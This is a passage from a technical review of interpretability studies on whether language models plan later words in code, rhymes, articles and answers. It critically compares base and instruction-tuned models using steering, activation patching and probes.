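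The steering test could have a similar effect. It finds programs where suppressing some cluster of features makes the model write a different program, and in all three planning cases that the paper presents in detail, the new program was wrong. If a program is this easy to disrupt, a slightly different model, such as the base model, may also get it wrong. The planning label would then predict the base model's failures even if the suppressed features had nothing to do with plans. One could test this by comparing exercises of similar length and difficulty, or by checking whether random steering disrupts the "improvisation" programs just as often.

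### Competing plans for a formula

Nainani and colleagues also ran their search on the base model to find out what it was doing, and they describe two of its failures.

One exercise asks for the *n*th tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with *n* layers. The formula is *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6, so the fifth is 5 × 6 × 7 / 6 = 35. After dealing with small values of *n*, the instruct model wrote the formula correctly:

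`return (n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`

When it was about to write the first bracket, features that promote "2" were already active. With these suppressed, it wrote `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1` instead, which gives 5 for the fifth number. Nainani and colleagues interpret the bracket as the first step towards the "2" in the last factor. (Their appendix gives the suppressed token as "1". This is probably a copying error, because "1" had already appeared in the function and was still there after steering, so it could not count as planned under their rules.)

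They trace the start of this plan to the word "find" in the instruction "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". The plan can't start there, because the model had not yet read what it was supposed to find. The exercise about divisible tuples opens with the same words, so the model's state at "find" is the same in both. A feature there may promote "2", and suppressing it evidently changed the program, but it cannot represent a decision to use this formula. Features at later positions could still represent a real plan, but the example shows that a feature can meet both criteria without being a plan.

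On the same exercise, the base model wrote the wrong formula, 1 + 2(*n* − 1). Nainani and colleagues found that it was planning for two tokens, the correct "2" and an incorrect "-". When they suppressed the features for "-", the base model produced the correct formula. They suggest that the base model was already planning, but that its plan was not yet specific enough, and that tuning removed the competing "-". One would expect this result if tuning changes which plan a model chooses.

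Suppressing the "-" features led the base model to write the correct formula. This is the most interesting result in the paper, because it shows that the model could produce that formula without further training. Whether it shows competing plans is harder to say. The wrong formula also contains a "2", so the features for "2" could have belonged to either formula and are not evidence that the base model was aiming at the correct one. Suppressing "-" may also simply have stopped the model from writing a minus sign. Only the wrong formula needs one, so anything that made minus signs less likely would favour the correct formula. A useful control would be to lower the probability of "-" in the model's output without changing its internal states. If the correct formula still appeared, the original result would not be evidence that the model had been planning for "-".

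### A wrong target

The other exercise gives a list of digits and asks for the largest number they can form, so [1, 2, 3] becomes 321. The instruct model began its solution with `digits.sort()` and then joined the digits from last to first. Just before it wrote "digits", a feature in layer 17 was promoting "sort". When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model instead wrote a program that began with `max_num = 0` and returned the largest single digit, 3. They report that the base model failed in the same way.

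This plan is more believable than the one for the tetrahedral numbers. The feature was active on the tab immediately before "digits", after the model had read the whole exercise. The plan is also very short, since only a full stop comes between "digits" and "sort". It is more like choosing "an" before "accountant" than preparing a rhyme a line ahead.

The paper is inconsistent about what the instruct model was planning. The section on the instruct model gives the target as "sort", but the comparison with the base model gives both the target and the suppressed feature as "digits". Only "sort" fits the paper's criteria. The word "digits" was the next token rather than a later one, and it had already appeared in the prompt, so the criteria would classify it as "can't say".

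The base model's supposed target, "max", has a similar problem. If its program began with `max_num`, then "max" was the next token. It could count as planned only if Nainani and colleagues had a later occurrence in mind, and they don't mention one. The base model may also have misinterpreted the exercise as a request for the largest digit, in which case its planning might have been fine.

Unlike in the tetrahedral case, where the right target was active but weaker than a competitor, the base model did not activate the right target at all here. Nainani and colleagues conclude that tuning helps a model select the right target tokens. But on this exercise the tuned model had a plan that the base model lacked, so one could just as well say that tuning created it. The base model surely had some representation of sorting, and perhaps also a way for that representation to influence the words leading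 up to "sort", but it did not activate "sort" at this point in this program.

Suppressing the "sort" direction in the instruct model shows that the model's output depended on it, but not whether the base model could have used it. Testing that would require adding the direction to the base model at the same tab, an experiment Nainani and colleagues do not report. If the base model then wrote `digits.sort()` and finished a correct program, the rest of the mechanism must have been there before tuning. If it wrote "sort" where it made no sense, or its output did not change, then tuning did more than select a target.

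### How well the evidence supports refinement

A single clear case of planning in the base model would show that tuning doesn't create all of it, so evidence of planning in the base model matters more than the pass rates. Nainani and colleagues write that the base model could still plan "in many cases", but they don't give a number or say what the search found on the seven planning exercises that the base model solved. If it planned on most of them, their conclusion would be much stronger. If it improvised on all seven and had no usable plan on the other six, the same pass rates would support the view that tuning created planning on these exercises.

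The case for planning in the base model depends on the two failures, and neither is a clear example of the model planning successfully. In one, the features for "2" fit both formulas, and the effect of suppressing "-" has a simpler explanation. In the other, the target may have been the next token.

The choice of autoencoders also favours the conclusion that tuning only refines what the base model already has. Nainani and colleagues used autoencoders from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). Those for the 2-billion-parameter model were trained on the base version's activations, using text similar to its pretraining data. For instruct models, *Gemma Scope* includes autoencoders only for three layers of the 9-billion-parameter version. The search could therefore miss a direction that tuning had added to the 2-billion-parameter instruct model, or attribute its effect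 to the most similar base-model features.

Nainani and colleagues acknowledge a possible mismatch, but cite earlier work finding that autoencoders trained on base models usually also work on their chat versions. This is a reasonable defence of the features they found, but it is less reassuring about features they might have missed, because an autoencoder can reconstruct most of a model's activations well and still lack the few directions that tuning added.

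Nainani and colleagues also looked only at MLP outputs, although attention heads have to carry a plan from the position where it arises to the positions where the model acts on it. If tuning mainly changed which earlier positions the heads attend to, both models could have the same MLP features while only the tuned model used them. They say their method could be extended to other parts of the model, but they have not done this.

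The published descriptions of the autoencoders conflict. Nainani and colleagues say they allow exactly 32 active features per layer and position and read the MLP's output before a normalization step. Lieberum and colleagues describe autoencoders with no fixed number of active features, trained on the output after that step. The second account is more likely to be correct, since clusters averaging 50 features from one layer and position could not exist if only 32 could be active. Whether the autoencoders were trained before or after normalization matters because that step rescales the MLP's output before the model adds it to the residual stream. Directions learned before the step would not quite match what the residual stream contains, so subtracting them would not cleanly remove a feature.

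The paper's abstract says the experiments show that tuning refines planning and doesn't create it, but later sections are more cautious. The section on the base model says tuning is "likely not the source of planning per se", and the conclusion says tuning may help a model choose between competing plans. The cautious versions fit the evidence better. The experiments give some reason to think that the base model had relevant knowledge it did not use well, as with the formula, but they do not rule out that tuning also built something new.

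### Later work

Nainani and colleagues posted the paper on 25 August 2025. They don't seem to have revised it since, and no one seems to have repeated the coding comparison. The models, exercises and code are all public, so other researchers could label the base model's programs on all 13 planning exercises and add the missing controls.

Related studies have mostly used other tasks. Maar and colleagues studied rhymes and answers to questions. They tested base and instruct versions of nearly all of their 23 models, including Gemma 2, and reported planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Nainani and colleagues themselves found that the instruct version of Gemma-2-2B improvised on the carrot couplet.

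*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), the closest later work on code, studied the base version of the same model. It used a different kind of feature dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million features, and looked for features that promote programming terms such as "int", "return" and "for". None of the 1,883 matches was specific to code. For example, features that promoted "for" also promoted the equivalent prepositions in Russian, German and Greek, so they represented the ordinary word rather than the Python keyword. Jacopin stresses that this result shows only that the dictionary lacks the features this method needs to locate plans, not that the model cannot plan in code.

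This is compatible with the results of Nainani and colleagues, whose planning features stood for "1", "2" and "sort". A model could plan a program using its ordinary representations of numbers and of the English verb "sort".

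## Causal experiments on rhymes, answers and grammatical agreement

Plans are easier to study in rhymes, short answers and grammatical agreement than in programs, because researchers know roughly which word should come later and can check whether the words before it fit. Three studies published in 2026 changed models' internal states on such tasks, and two of them also compared base models with tuned ones.

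### Steering rhymes in 23 models

In January 2026, Maar and colleagues reported experiments on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. These seem to be 11 pairs of base and instruct versions, plus the instruct version of Qwen3 32B, which has no public base version. The team wanted a method simple enough to use on many models. In a funding proposal on Manifund, Maar estimated computing would cost about $600.

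They chose ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines from each family to build steering vectors, the scaled differences between a model's average states for two rhyme families, and kept the other 20 for testing. They tried adding each vector at the last word of the first line and at the newline after it, in every layer, and kept the combination of position and layer with the largest effect. Each first line followed the plain heading "A rhyming couplet:", so the base models did not need to process a chat format. The models completed each test line 50 times, producing 1,000 second lines for each rhyme family.

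Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, base or tuned. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed correctly without steering. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were also the worst at rhyming.

Maar and colleagues added a regeneration test for backward planning, because a new rhyme doesn't show that the model prepared for it. For example, the first line might end in "brick" and the model might write "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They would then remove the first line and "trick", and have the same model continue "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model still tends to choose a word ending in "-ick" without the first line to rhyme with, the rest of the second line must favour such a word. The chance level was the average rate at which words from the other rhyme families appeared.

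Every model, including every base model, scored above chance. This is the broadest evidence so far that base models choose words to suit an upcoming rhyme.

Subject matter could explain part of the result. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, so the second line often will be too, and it may suggest the word "light" even if the model wrote it without a plan. Steering largely avoids this problem because it keeps the first line the same and changes only the rhyme. Lines the models wrote under steering led back to the new rhyme family about as often as ordinary lines led back to the original one. The steering vectors might also carry some subject matter, but Maar and colleagues rewrote the training lines for rhyme families where one final word was too common.

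In one of their examples, Gemma2 9B normally followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words "bathed in a golden" show the kind of preparation involved, because they suit "light" much better than "sing".

### Why tuned models score higher

The tuned models generally rhymed more often than their base versions and did better on the regeneration test. Steering also changed their predictions for the middle of the second line more than it did the base models'. Maar and colleagues measured this by counting the positions where the most likely next token changed, and those where the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions was greater than 1. The base Gemma 2 models scored unusually high on the second measure, but the other measures did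 not show the same pattern. The researchers suggest that typical post-training may boost planning.

The scores don't show whether tuned models plan better or just try to rhyme more often. The regeneration rate is an average over all of a model's second lines, including those that don't rhyme. Suppose that in both versions of a model, 40% of rhyming lines lead back to the right family, compared with 5% of other lines. If the base model rhymes half the time and the tuned model 80% of the time, their scores will be

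base: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%
tuned: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%

The tuned model scores higher although it prepares no better for the rhymes it makes, perhaps because it recognized more often that the task was to finish a couplet. Comparing only couplets that rhyme would separate this effect from better preparation.

Tuned models also tend to write less varied text. Each model regenerates the endings of its own lines, so a model that relies on stock phrases such as "day and night" will recover its endings easily. The chance level corrects for rhyme families that a model uses often, but not for this predictability. Having a single model complete the lines from both versions would help control for it.

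Better rhyming doesn't seem to require earlier planning, either. When Maar and colleagues looked only at cases where the model rhymed reliably, the point at which steering first affected the second line had little to do with how well the model rhymed. Some models produced the rhyming word before the line had come to a natural end.

### Rhymes stored at the line break

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the important "rabbit" features were active on the newline between the two lines. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect in only two of the models they tested, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. It worked in both the base and tuned versions of each.

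This matters more for the origin of planning than the difference in scores does. Every tuned model that handled rhymes this way had a base version that did too, which suggests that post-training did not create the method. Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B seem to have learned it in pretraining and kept it through post-training.

In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues also found an autoencoder feature that was active on words rhyming with "night". It was also active on the newline after a first line ending in such a word, but not on the newline after the second line, when no further rhyme was due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was active on the rhyming words but not on the newlines, which fits the failure of newline steering in that model.

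Maar and colleagues then traced how the rhyme reached the second line in the instruct version of Gemma2 9B. Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, read from the last word of the first line and the newline after it. In four couplets, copying only these heads' outputs from a steered run into an unsteered one reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. The heads attended to the same two places throughout the second line but mostly affected the output near the end of the line. Maar and colleagues did not repeat this analysis on the base version, so although both versions store the rhyme in the same place, they may not use the same heads to retrieve it.

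In May 2026, Ma and Rui studied the line break in 14 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from the model's states, and tested them on 200. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the newline did clearly better than one at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency.

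Activation patching was used to test whether the models relied on this information, with five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "silent doom" and "silent dread". In Gemma-3-27B, copying the newline state at layer 33 from one prompt to the other made the second line rhyme with the source prompt's word 63% of the time (95% interval, 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because the rate varied from 40% to 90% across the pairs. Around layer 30, the effect of patching the last word fell sharply as the effect of patching the newline rose.

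The other models took the rhyme from the last word throughout. When Ma and Rui patched all layers at once, the second line rhymed with the other word at these rates:

| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
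| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They ran the original line with only the last word's state replaced, recorded the five heads' outputs at the newline, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. The second line then rhymed with the other word 57% of the time, which was about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole newline state. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

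They don't say which checkpoints were base models and which were tuned. Qwen3 32B must have been tuned, since it has no public base version. For Gemma-3-27B, the omission matters less because Maar and colleagues found the line-break effect in both the base and tuned versions. But nobody has shown that the same five heads carry the rhyme before and after tuning. Running the head experiment on both versions would directly test whether tuning preserved the mechanism.

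The patching results also test only whether an early state causes the later rhyme, not whether it changes the words in between. Ma and Rui scored the final rhyme, and the prompts in their appendix already contain the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". Maar and colleagues provide evidence about the words in between for Gemma3 27B, where steering at the newline gave planning scores similar to those from steering at the last word.

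### Whether small models plan their rhymes

Maar and colleagues report planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. But Nainani and colleagues found that the instruct version of Gemma-2-2B improvised when it followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both of their criteria for planning, and features promoting "habit" affected the output only when "habit" was the next word.

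The two findings are compatible, since Maar and colleagues report averages over many couplets and Nainani and colleagues examined one. The text of that couplet looks improvised, because "a crunchy" leads poorly into "habit". Nainani and colleagues did not test the base version on the couplet, so their result can't show what effect tuning had.

The difference in definitions matters here too, since Nainani and colleagues looked for the exact later word and Maar and colleagues only for its rhyme family. In the circuit for "habit", Nainani and colleagues did find features for sounds such as "/et/" and for compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". Such sound features might be part of what Maar and colleagues changed with their steering vectors, so both groups could have been looking at similar information and labeling it differently.

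Models of this size may plan little beyond the rhyme family. Maar and colleagues tried to make two models end a line in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, by steering at the newline. They could change the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than when they steered toward a whole rhyme family. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

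Steering at the last word of the first line also may not change a plan. Suppose the line ends in "brick" and the vector makes the model process that word as if it rhymed with "rain". The model will then write a second line that rhymes with "rain", but it could do this either by planning the line or by choosing a rhyming word only when it reaches the end.

Patching the state at the last word is close to editing the prompt. Ma and Rui's paired lines are identical up to that word, so replacing its state in every layer gives the rest of the model almost exactly what it would have received from the other line. The last-word rates in the table therefore measure little more than how often each model rhymes. Patching a single layer often has a similar effect. Four of the five successful last-word examples that Ma and Rui print come from the first three layers, where the model has processed little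 beyond the word itself. Maar and colleagues likewise found that last-word steering usually worked in lower layers.

So a change of rhyme after last-word steering is weak evidence of forward planning. The regeneration test avoids this problem because it concerns the words before the rhyme. If changing the sound of "brick" makes the model write a phrase that leads naturally to "rain", information about the rhyme must have influenced that phrase. This holds whether the model stored the information at the line break or kept retrieving it from the last word, so the lack of a newline effect in Llama-3 70B doesn't show that this model improvises.

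Hanna and Ameisen were less convinced that models prepare for their rhymes. They tested tuned Qwen-3 models on 985 first lines. The largest model whose circuits they studied had 14 billion parameters and produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. In most of the circuits they examined, the model began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending caused attention heads to attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

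Hanna and Ameisen tested these features by suppressing the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and amplifying the sound from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words before it also changed. To find out whether those words suited the new rhyme, they removed the final word from both the original second line and the steered one, then kept steering while the model filled in each gap. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both lines, so the changed words did not seem to have made it more likely.

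This test is probably less sensitive than the one used by Maar and colleagues. A model still receiving the new rhyme sound can often find a suitable word in either line, which would hide a modest difference between them. In the regeneration test, the model can use only the words of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen saw slight signs of preparation in their larger models. In a minority of circuits, they found features for a specific word, such as "night", that were active shortly before it, in phrases like "in the night". When they amplified such features while a model continued a children's story, about 10% of the 14-billion-parameter model's outputs contained the word, made sense and had adapted the preceding words to it.

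In small models, the rhyme sound probably sometimes influences the last few words of a line. This counts as planning under the broader definition, but it is much weaker than the planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku's carrot couplet, where features for a particular word were active before the line began. Current evidence suggests that base models have this weaker ability too, and that two of them also store the rhyme at the line break.

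### Articles chosen to fit an answer

Maar and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on short answers. They paired nouns that take "an" with nouns that take "a", such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote questions with each noun as the answer. They built steering vectors the same way as for rhymes, using the states near the end of the questions, and added them while the model read a question whose answer was the other noun. If steering an "elephant" question towards "whale" makes the model write "a" instead of "an", the upcoming answer seems to have influenced the word before it.

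The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. On questions that strongly suggested one answer, steering produced the target noun much less often than asking about that noun did, and the difference between base and tuned models was unclear. Tuned models responded more strongly to steering than base models did on more neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

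The change of article is not conclusive evidence of planning. Each vector contrasts a noun that takes "an" with one that takes "a", so it may encode a preference for the article as well as the noun. Writing "a" would then make "whale" more likely than "elephant", even if the model had not already selected a particular noun.

A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B included the question "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", with an answer that began "Now there". The model normally continued with "are 3". When steered towards 1 at the question mark, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When Maar and colleagues inserted "is" instead of steering, the model never wrote "1", so in this case the steering vector must have changed the answer as well as the verb.

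But across all the test questions, steering from 3 towards 1 changed the number only 9% of the time. Steering from 1 towards 3 made the model write "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the number to 3. So the verb can change without the answer changing, and this could also be true of articles. Maar and colleagues don't say whether they used the base or the tuned version here.

Hanna and Ameisen provide stronger evidence because they changed features for particular later words. Their main experiments, published in April 2026, used tuned Qwen-3 models. In one task, the models completed 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", 105 of which required "an". In another, they completed 360 small subtraction stories with "is" or "are" and a number.

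They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active just before the article or verb and represented the word that should follow. To be selected, it had to make that word or its beginning more likely, or the word had to appear in at least half of the ten texts that activated the feature most. They then made two changes:

- Where the model had chosen the right article, they set the planning features to zero. This lowered the probability of "an" where "an" was correct.
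- Where the model had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied the features by five. This greatly raised the probability of "an" where "an" was correct.

Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a". Since "a" is far more common in English, a model can usually get it right by default and needs information about the noun only to predict "an". Similarly, in the verb task, the features affected only the examples that needed "is".

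The verb task makes it less plausible that a model treats "an accountant" as a single long word and starts writing it when it chooses "an", because "is 1" in "there is 1 dog left" is not a natural unit. A small test in Chinese also supports planning. Chinese nouns take different measure words, similar to "head" in "four head of cattle". When Hanna and Ameisen exchanged the planning features of two sentences, the largest model switched to the expected measure word in 52% of cases. In a Spanish test of "el" and "la", however, they found few planning features, and changing them had little effect.

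Larger models were better at choosing "an" when it was required. The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models fell in between, and amplifying their planning features improved their performance. When these two models failed to choose "an", they had far fewer active planning features than when they succeeded. They could already use a planned noun to select the article, but the noun was often too weakly represented when the article had to be chosen.

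### Base and tuned Qwen-3 on the same tasks

In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen ran the base versions of all five Qwen-3 models on the article and verb tasks. The base models did slightly better on articles. Both versions chose "a" about equally well, but base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters were consistently better at choosing "an".

The tuned models were much better at choosing verbs. Both versions usually chose "are" correctly, but only the tuned models became good at choosing "is". They did so at 8 billion parameters, while no base model did, even at 14 billion. The base models could do the arithmetic, since they still gave the right number when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb.

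Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to training data. Descriptions followed by nouns resemble ordinary pretraining text, while the verb task involves mathematics, which post-training emphasizes. The prompts may also have contributed. In the article task, the tuned model had to continue the user's message, which suits a base model better than an assistant. In the verb task, it followed an instruction to repeat and complete a sentence. Hanna and Ameisen removed this instruction for the base models but say this made little difference.

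The results on "a" and "an" make it hard to argue that planning generally requires tuning. A model must use some information about the coming noun to choose reliably between the two, and the base models used it at least as well as the tuned ones. However, Hanna and Ameisen did not trace circuits in the base models, so we don't know whether both versions use the same features.

The verb results are the best evidence in these studies that tuning might add something. A base model that writes "are" and then correctly writes "1" can calculate the answer, but it doesn't use the answer to choose the verb. It may not have calculated the number before it had to write the verb, or it may have represented the number in time but lacked a working connection from the number to the verb. Tuning could have moved the calculation earlier in the first case, or built or strengthened the connection in the second.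 Under a strict causal definition of planning, either change could turn a model that improvises on this task into one that plans.

Repeating an experiment that Hanna and Ameisen ran on the tuned models could help decide between these explanations. One would find features representing "1" in the base model just before the verb and amplify them. If there were few such features but amplifying or adding them made the model write "is", the connection was there before tuning. If the features were already active and strengthening them had no effect, tuning probably built the connection.

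Hanna and Ameisen think that models develop separate planning mechanisms for different tasks, starting where planning is common and useful. If so, tuning may also affect tasks differently. It could leave an existing mechanism for articles almost unchanged and build one for verbs in arithmetic stories, without giving the model a general ability to plan.

### The effect of tuning compared with the effect of scale

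Scale matters much more than tuning for choosing articles. Among the tuned Qwen-3 models, the one with 1.7 billion parameters failed completely at choosing "an", while the one with 14 billion succeeded more than 80% of the time. Tuning made performance on this choice slightly worse. Tuning did help with verbs, where scale did not, and the tuned 8-billion-parameter model did better than a base model almost twice its size.

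Maar and colleagues found that rhyming improved with model size and instruction tuning, but also depended on the model family. The tuned Gemma3 1B rhymed better than the base Llama and Qwen models, including one with 14 billion parameters. It also rhymed slightly better than the tuned Qwen3 8B, so some of its advantage must come from whatever makes Gemma models good at rhyming. Comparisons within a family are safer, and they generally showed higher scores for larger models and for tuned models.

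Neither tuning nor scale alone explains which models store the rhyme at the line break. Gemma2 9B does so in both its base and instruction-tuned versions, while the larger Gemma3 12B and Llama-3 70B don't. Something else about the architecture or pretraining must matter, but Ma and Rui don't identify it.

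## Reading later text from hidden states and repeated samples

Causal experiments work best on a few words, but most answers from a chat model are much longer. To look for planning in ordinary answers, researchers have mostly used two methods that leave the model unchanged. They train probes to predict a property of an answer before the model writes it, or they collect many answers to the same prompt and look for shared text. Tuned models generally seem to plan more than base models by both measures. However, both measures also pick up text that is merely easy to predict.

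### Predicting an answer from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, made the broadest comparison of this kind. They gave a model a prompt, recorded its internal states just before the first word of the answer, and trained small neural networks on those states to predict one of six properties:

- the number of tokens in the answer
- the number of steps in the solution to a mathematics problem
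- the animal that the model would introduce into a story
- the option it would choose in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether it would judge a factual statement correctly

The researchers chose properties that the first word would not reveal. If a model answers yes-or-no questions in either French or English, for example, a probe could distinguish a later "oui" from a later "yes" just by detecting the language. So they asked for an explanation before the multiple-choice answer.

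They tested the base and tuned versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For the two numerical properties, they measured how well the probe put the answers in order, using Spearman's correlation. A score of 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation. They also tested each probe on a second set of prompts that it had not trained on. In this table, the base model's score comes first and the tuned model's second:

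| Model | Length | Length, second set | Steps | Steps, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.64, 0.83 | 0.34, 0.56 | 0.65, 0.67 | 0.55, 0.47 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.57, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.64 | 0.84, 0.82 | 0.66, 0.66 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.53, 0.80 | 0.23, 0.47 | 0.63, 0.71 | 0.50, 0.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.41, 0.84 | 0.35, 0.59 | 0.67, 0.80 | 0.57, 0.53 |

Dong and colleagues report that probes for the other four properties did clearly better than chance on both versions. They conclude that models learn to plan content and behaviour in pretraining, but that tuning needs to reinforce the planning of structure (length and number of steps).

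Only the scores for length support the conclusion that structure needs tuning. For reasoning steps, the base version of Qwen2 did slightly better than the tuned version on the first set of problems, and the two versions of Mistral were almost equal. On the second set, no tuned model beat its base version. By another measure, Pearson's correlation, the base version of Llama 2 scored 0.56 on the second set and the tuned version scored 0.12.

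### Different prompts for the two versions

Differences in prompt format seriously confound the comparison of lengths. The tuned models received each question in their usual chat format, while the base models received it after two example questions with answers, each answer followed by an end-of-response marker. A base model's answer ended when the model copied this marker, so the answer's length depended partly on how well the model had picked up the pattern from the two examples.

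The sample answers may also have made the base models' answers more alike in length. The charts of predicted and actual lengths extend to 800 or 1,000 tokens for the tuned models but only 400 or 500 for the base models. A probe that is typically wrong by 50 tokens can tell that a 700-token answer is longer than a 100-token one, but it will often misjudge which is longer when the answers are 150 and 200 tokens. A narrower range therefore lowers the correlation even if the probe's typical error is the same.

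The story prompts differed too. Those for base models included four sample continuations, featuring an owl, a rabbit, a puppy and a squirrel, while those for tuned models included none. Dong and colleagues then kept each model's four most common animals, so the set of animals the probes had to distinguish may have differed between models. They left base models out of their study of model size, partly because larger base models did not follow instructions when given the same prompts.

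Even with identical prompts, a probe might score better on the tuned model because that model's answers are easier to predict, not because its internal states contain more information about them. A request for ten tips usually gets a longer answer than a request for a definition, and any model that understands the request will represent this difference. If tuning teaches a model to answer each kind of request at a standard length, the length becomes easier to predict from the request, even if the model represents the request exactly as before. One could check this by training a probe on the base model's states to predict the length of the tuned model's answers. If it did as well as a probe on the tuned model's own states, the tuned model's states would not need to contain any extra information about its answer.

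The same problem affects the two behavioural properties. A probe that predicts whether an answer will be correct may simply detect that the question is hard, and a model that gets a hard medical question wrong presumably did not plan the error.

The probes may also have used text the model had already written. Dong and colleagues enlarged their data with answers cut off partway through, and for mathematics problems they counted the remaining steps. They don't say whether these examples contributed to the main scores.

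In a separate test, they applied the probes at different points in the answer. For story characters and correctness, accuracy was high at the start, lower in the middle and high again near the end. They suggest that the model outlines its answer, concentrates on the next few words and then returns to the outline. But the model could still be following the outline in the middle by reading it from an earlier position, without copying it to every later one. The probes may also have been less accurate there because the model represents the information differently in the middle of an answer.

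Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether these representations influence the answer. Other researchers still treat a successful probe as evidence of planning. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how models follow length instructions, interprets a correlation between the hidden state at the first generated token and the final length as a sign that the model has already settled on a length.

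### Changing the animal in a story

Hanna and Ameisen checked whether the story probe had detected a plan. They took the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked tuned Qwen-3 models and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to add a sentence that introduced a new animal. For each model, they kept the prompts that led to its four most common animals, usually at least 600 prompts, and trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

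The probe worked well on some models. F1 score is a measure of accuracy, and guessing among four equally common animals would give a score of about 0.25. The probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 for Llama-3-8B at every layer except the first, close to 0.6 for Qwen-3 8B and 32B, and below 0.5 for the other Qwen-3 models.

They then paired prompts that led to different animals, such as a fox and an owl. While the model processed the fox prompt, they replaced its last-token state in every layer with the state from the owl prompt. If this state contained a plan to write about an owl, the model should have switched to an owl. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they patched. The animal changed to any other animal, including the expected one, in fewer than 30% of cases. Patching had a larger effect on Llama-3-8B than on the Qwen-3 models, but even there it usually left the animal unchanged.

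Some of the successes may have been luck. If patching only disturbed the model and made it choose at random among the other three animals, a third of the changes would match the owl prompt. With changes in 30% of cases, 10% of all cases would match by chance alone.

This is good evidence that the state at the last token does not determine which animal the model writes about, although a probe can often predict the animal from that state. It does not rule out a plan elsewhere in the model. The fox prompt's opening sentence was still in the context, and the model could attend to it at every later step. Information about the animal might also be spread over several positions, and one would then have to patch them all.

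The stories themselves show little sign of planning. In one of them, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". Many animals are small and curious, so Hanna and Ameisen doubt that the model prepared the sentence for a fox. Under their definition, choosing the fox at the start would not by itself count as planning backward.

This check covered only tuned models, so it doesn't show whether base and tuned versions differ. But if a probe can predict the animal in a tuned model that hasn't planned it, similar success on a base model is poor evidence that the base model learned to plan stories in pretraining.

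### A hundred answers to the same question

The strongest early case that tuning adds something new comes from repeated samples. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) collected 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts from base models and from versions tuned with human feedback. A tuned model's answers to the same prompt often shared long identical passages, even when the wording between those passages varied.

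They tried to separate this from a general lack of variety. At each step, their models sampled from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities added up to at least a chosen number, *p*. They used *p* = 0.9 for tuned models and *p* = 0.7 for base models, since a lower value makes text less varied. With these settings, 44% of the four-token sequences from the tuned Llama 2 70B were unique, compared with 49% for the base version. For Llama 2 7B, the tuned model was slightly more varied, at 45% against 40%.

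The tuned models still repeated far more long sequences across answers than the base models did. On average, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of a tuned model's answers, almost twice the share for a base model. About a quarter of the tuned answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence.

To find where the answers shared text, Li and colleagues lined them up with software biologists use to compare DNA and proteins. They looked for "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that appeared at the same place in at least 20% of the answers. When they asked the tuned Llama 2 70B to explain gene editing, its answers contained several anchor spans in the same order, like the headings of an outline. The base model's answers to the same prompt had none. Across all prompts, the tuned models' answers overlapped most near the beginning and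 the end.

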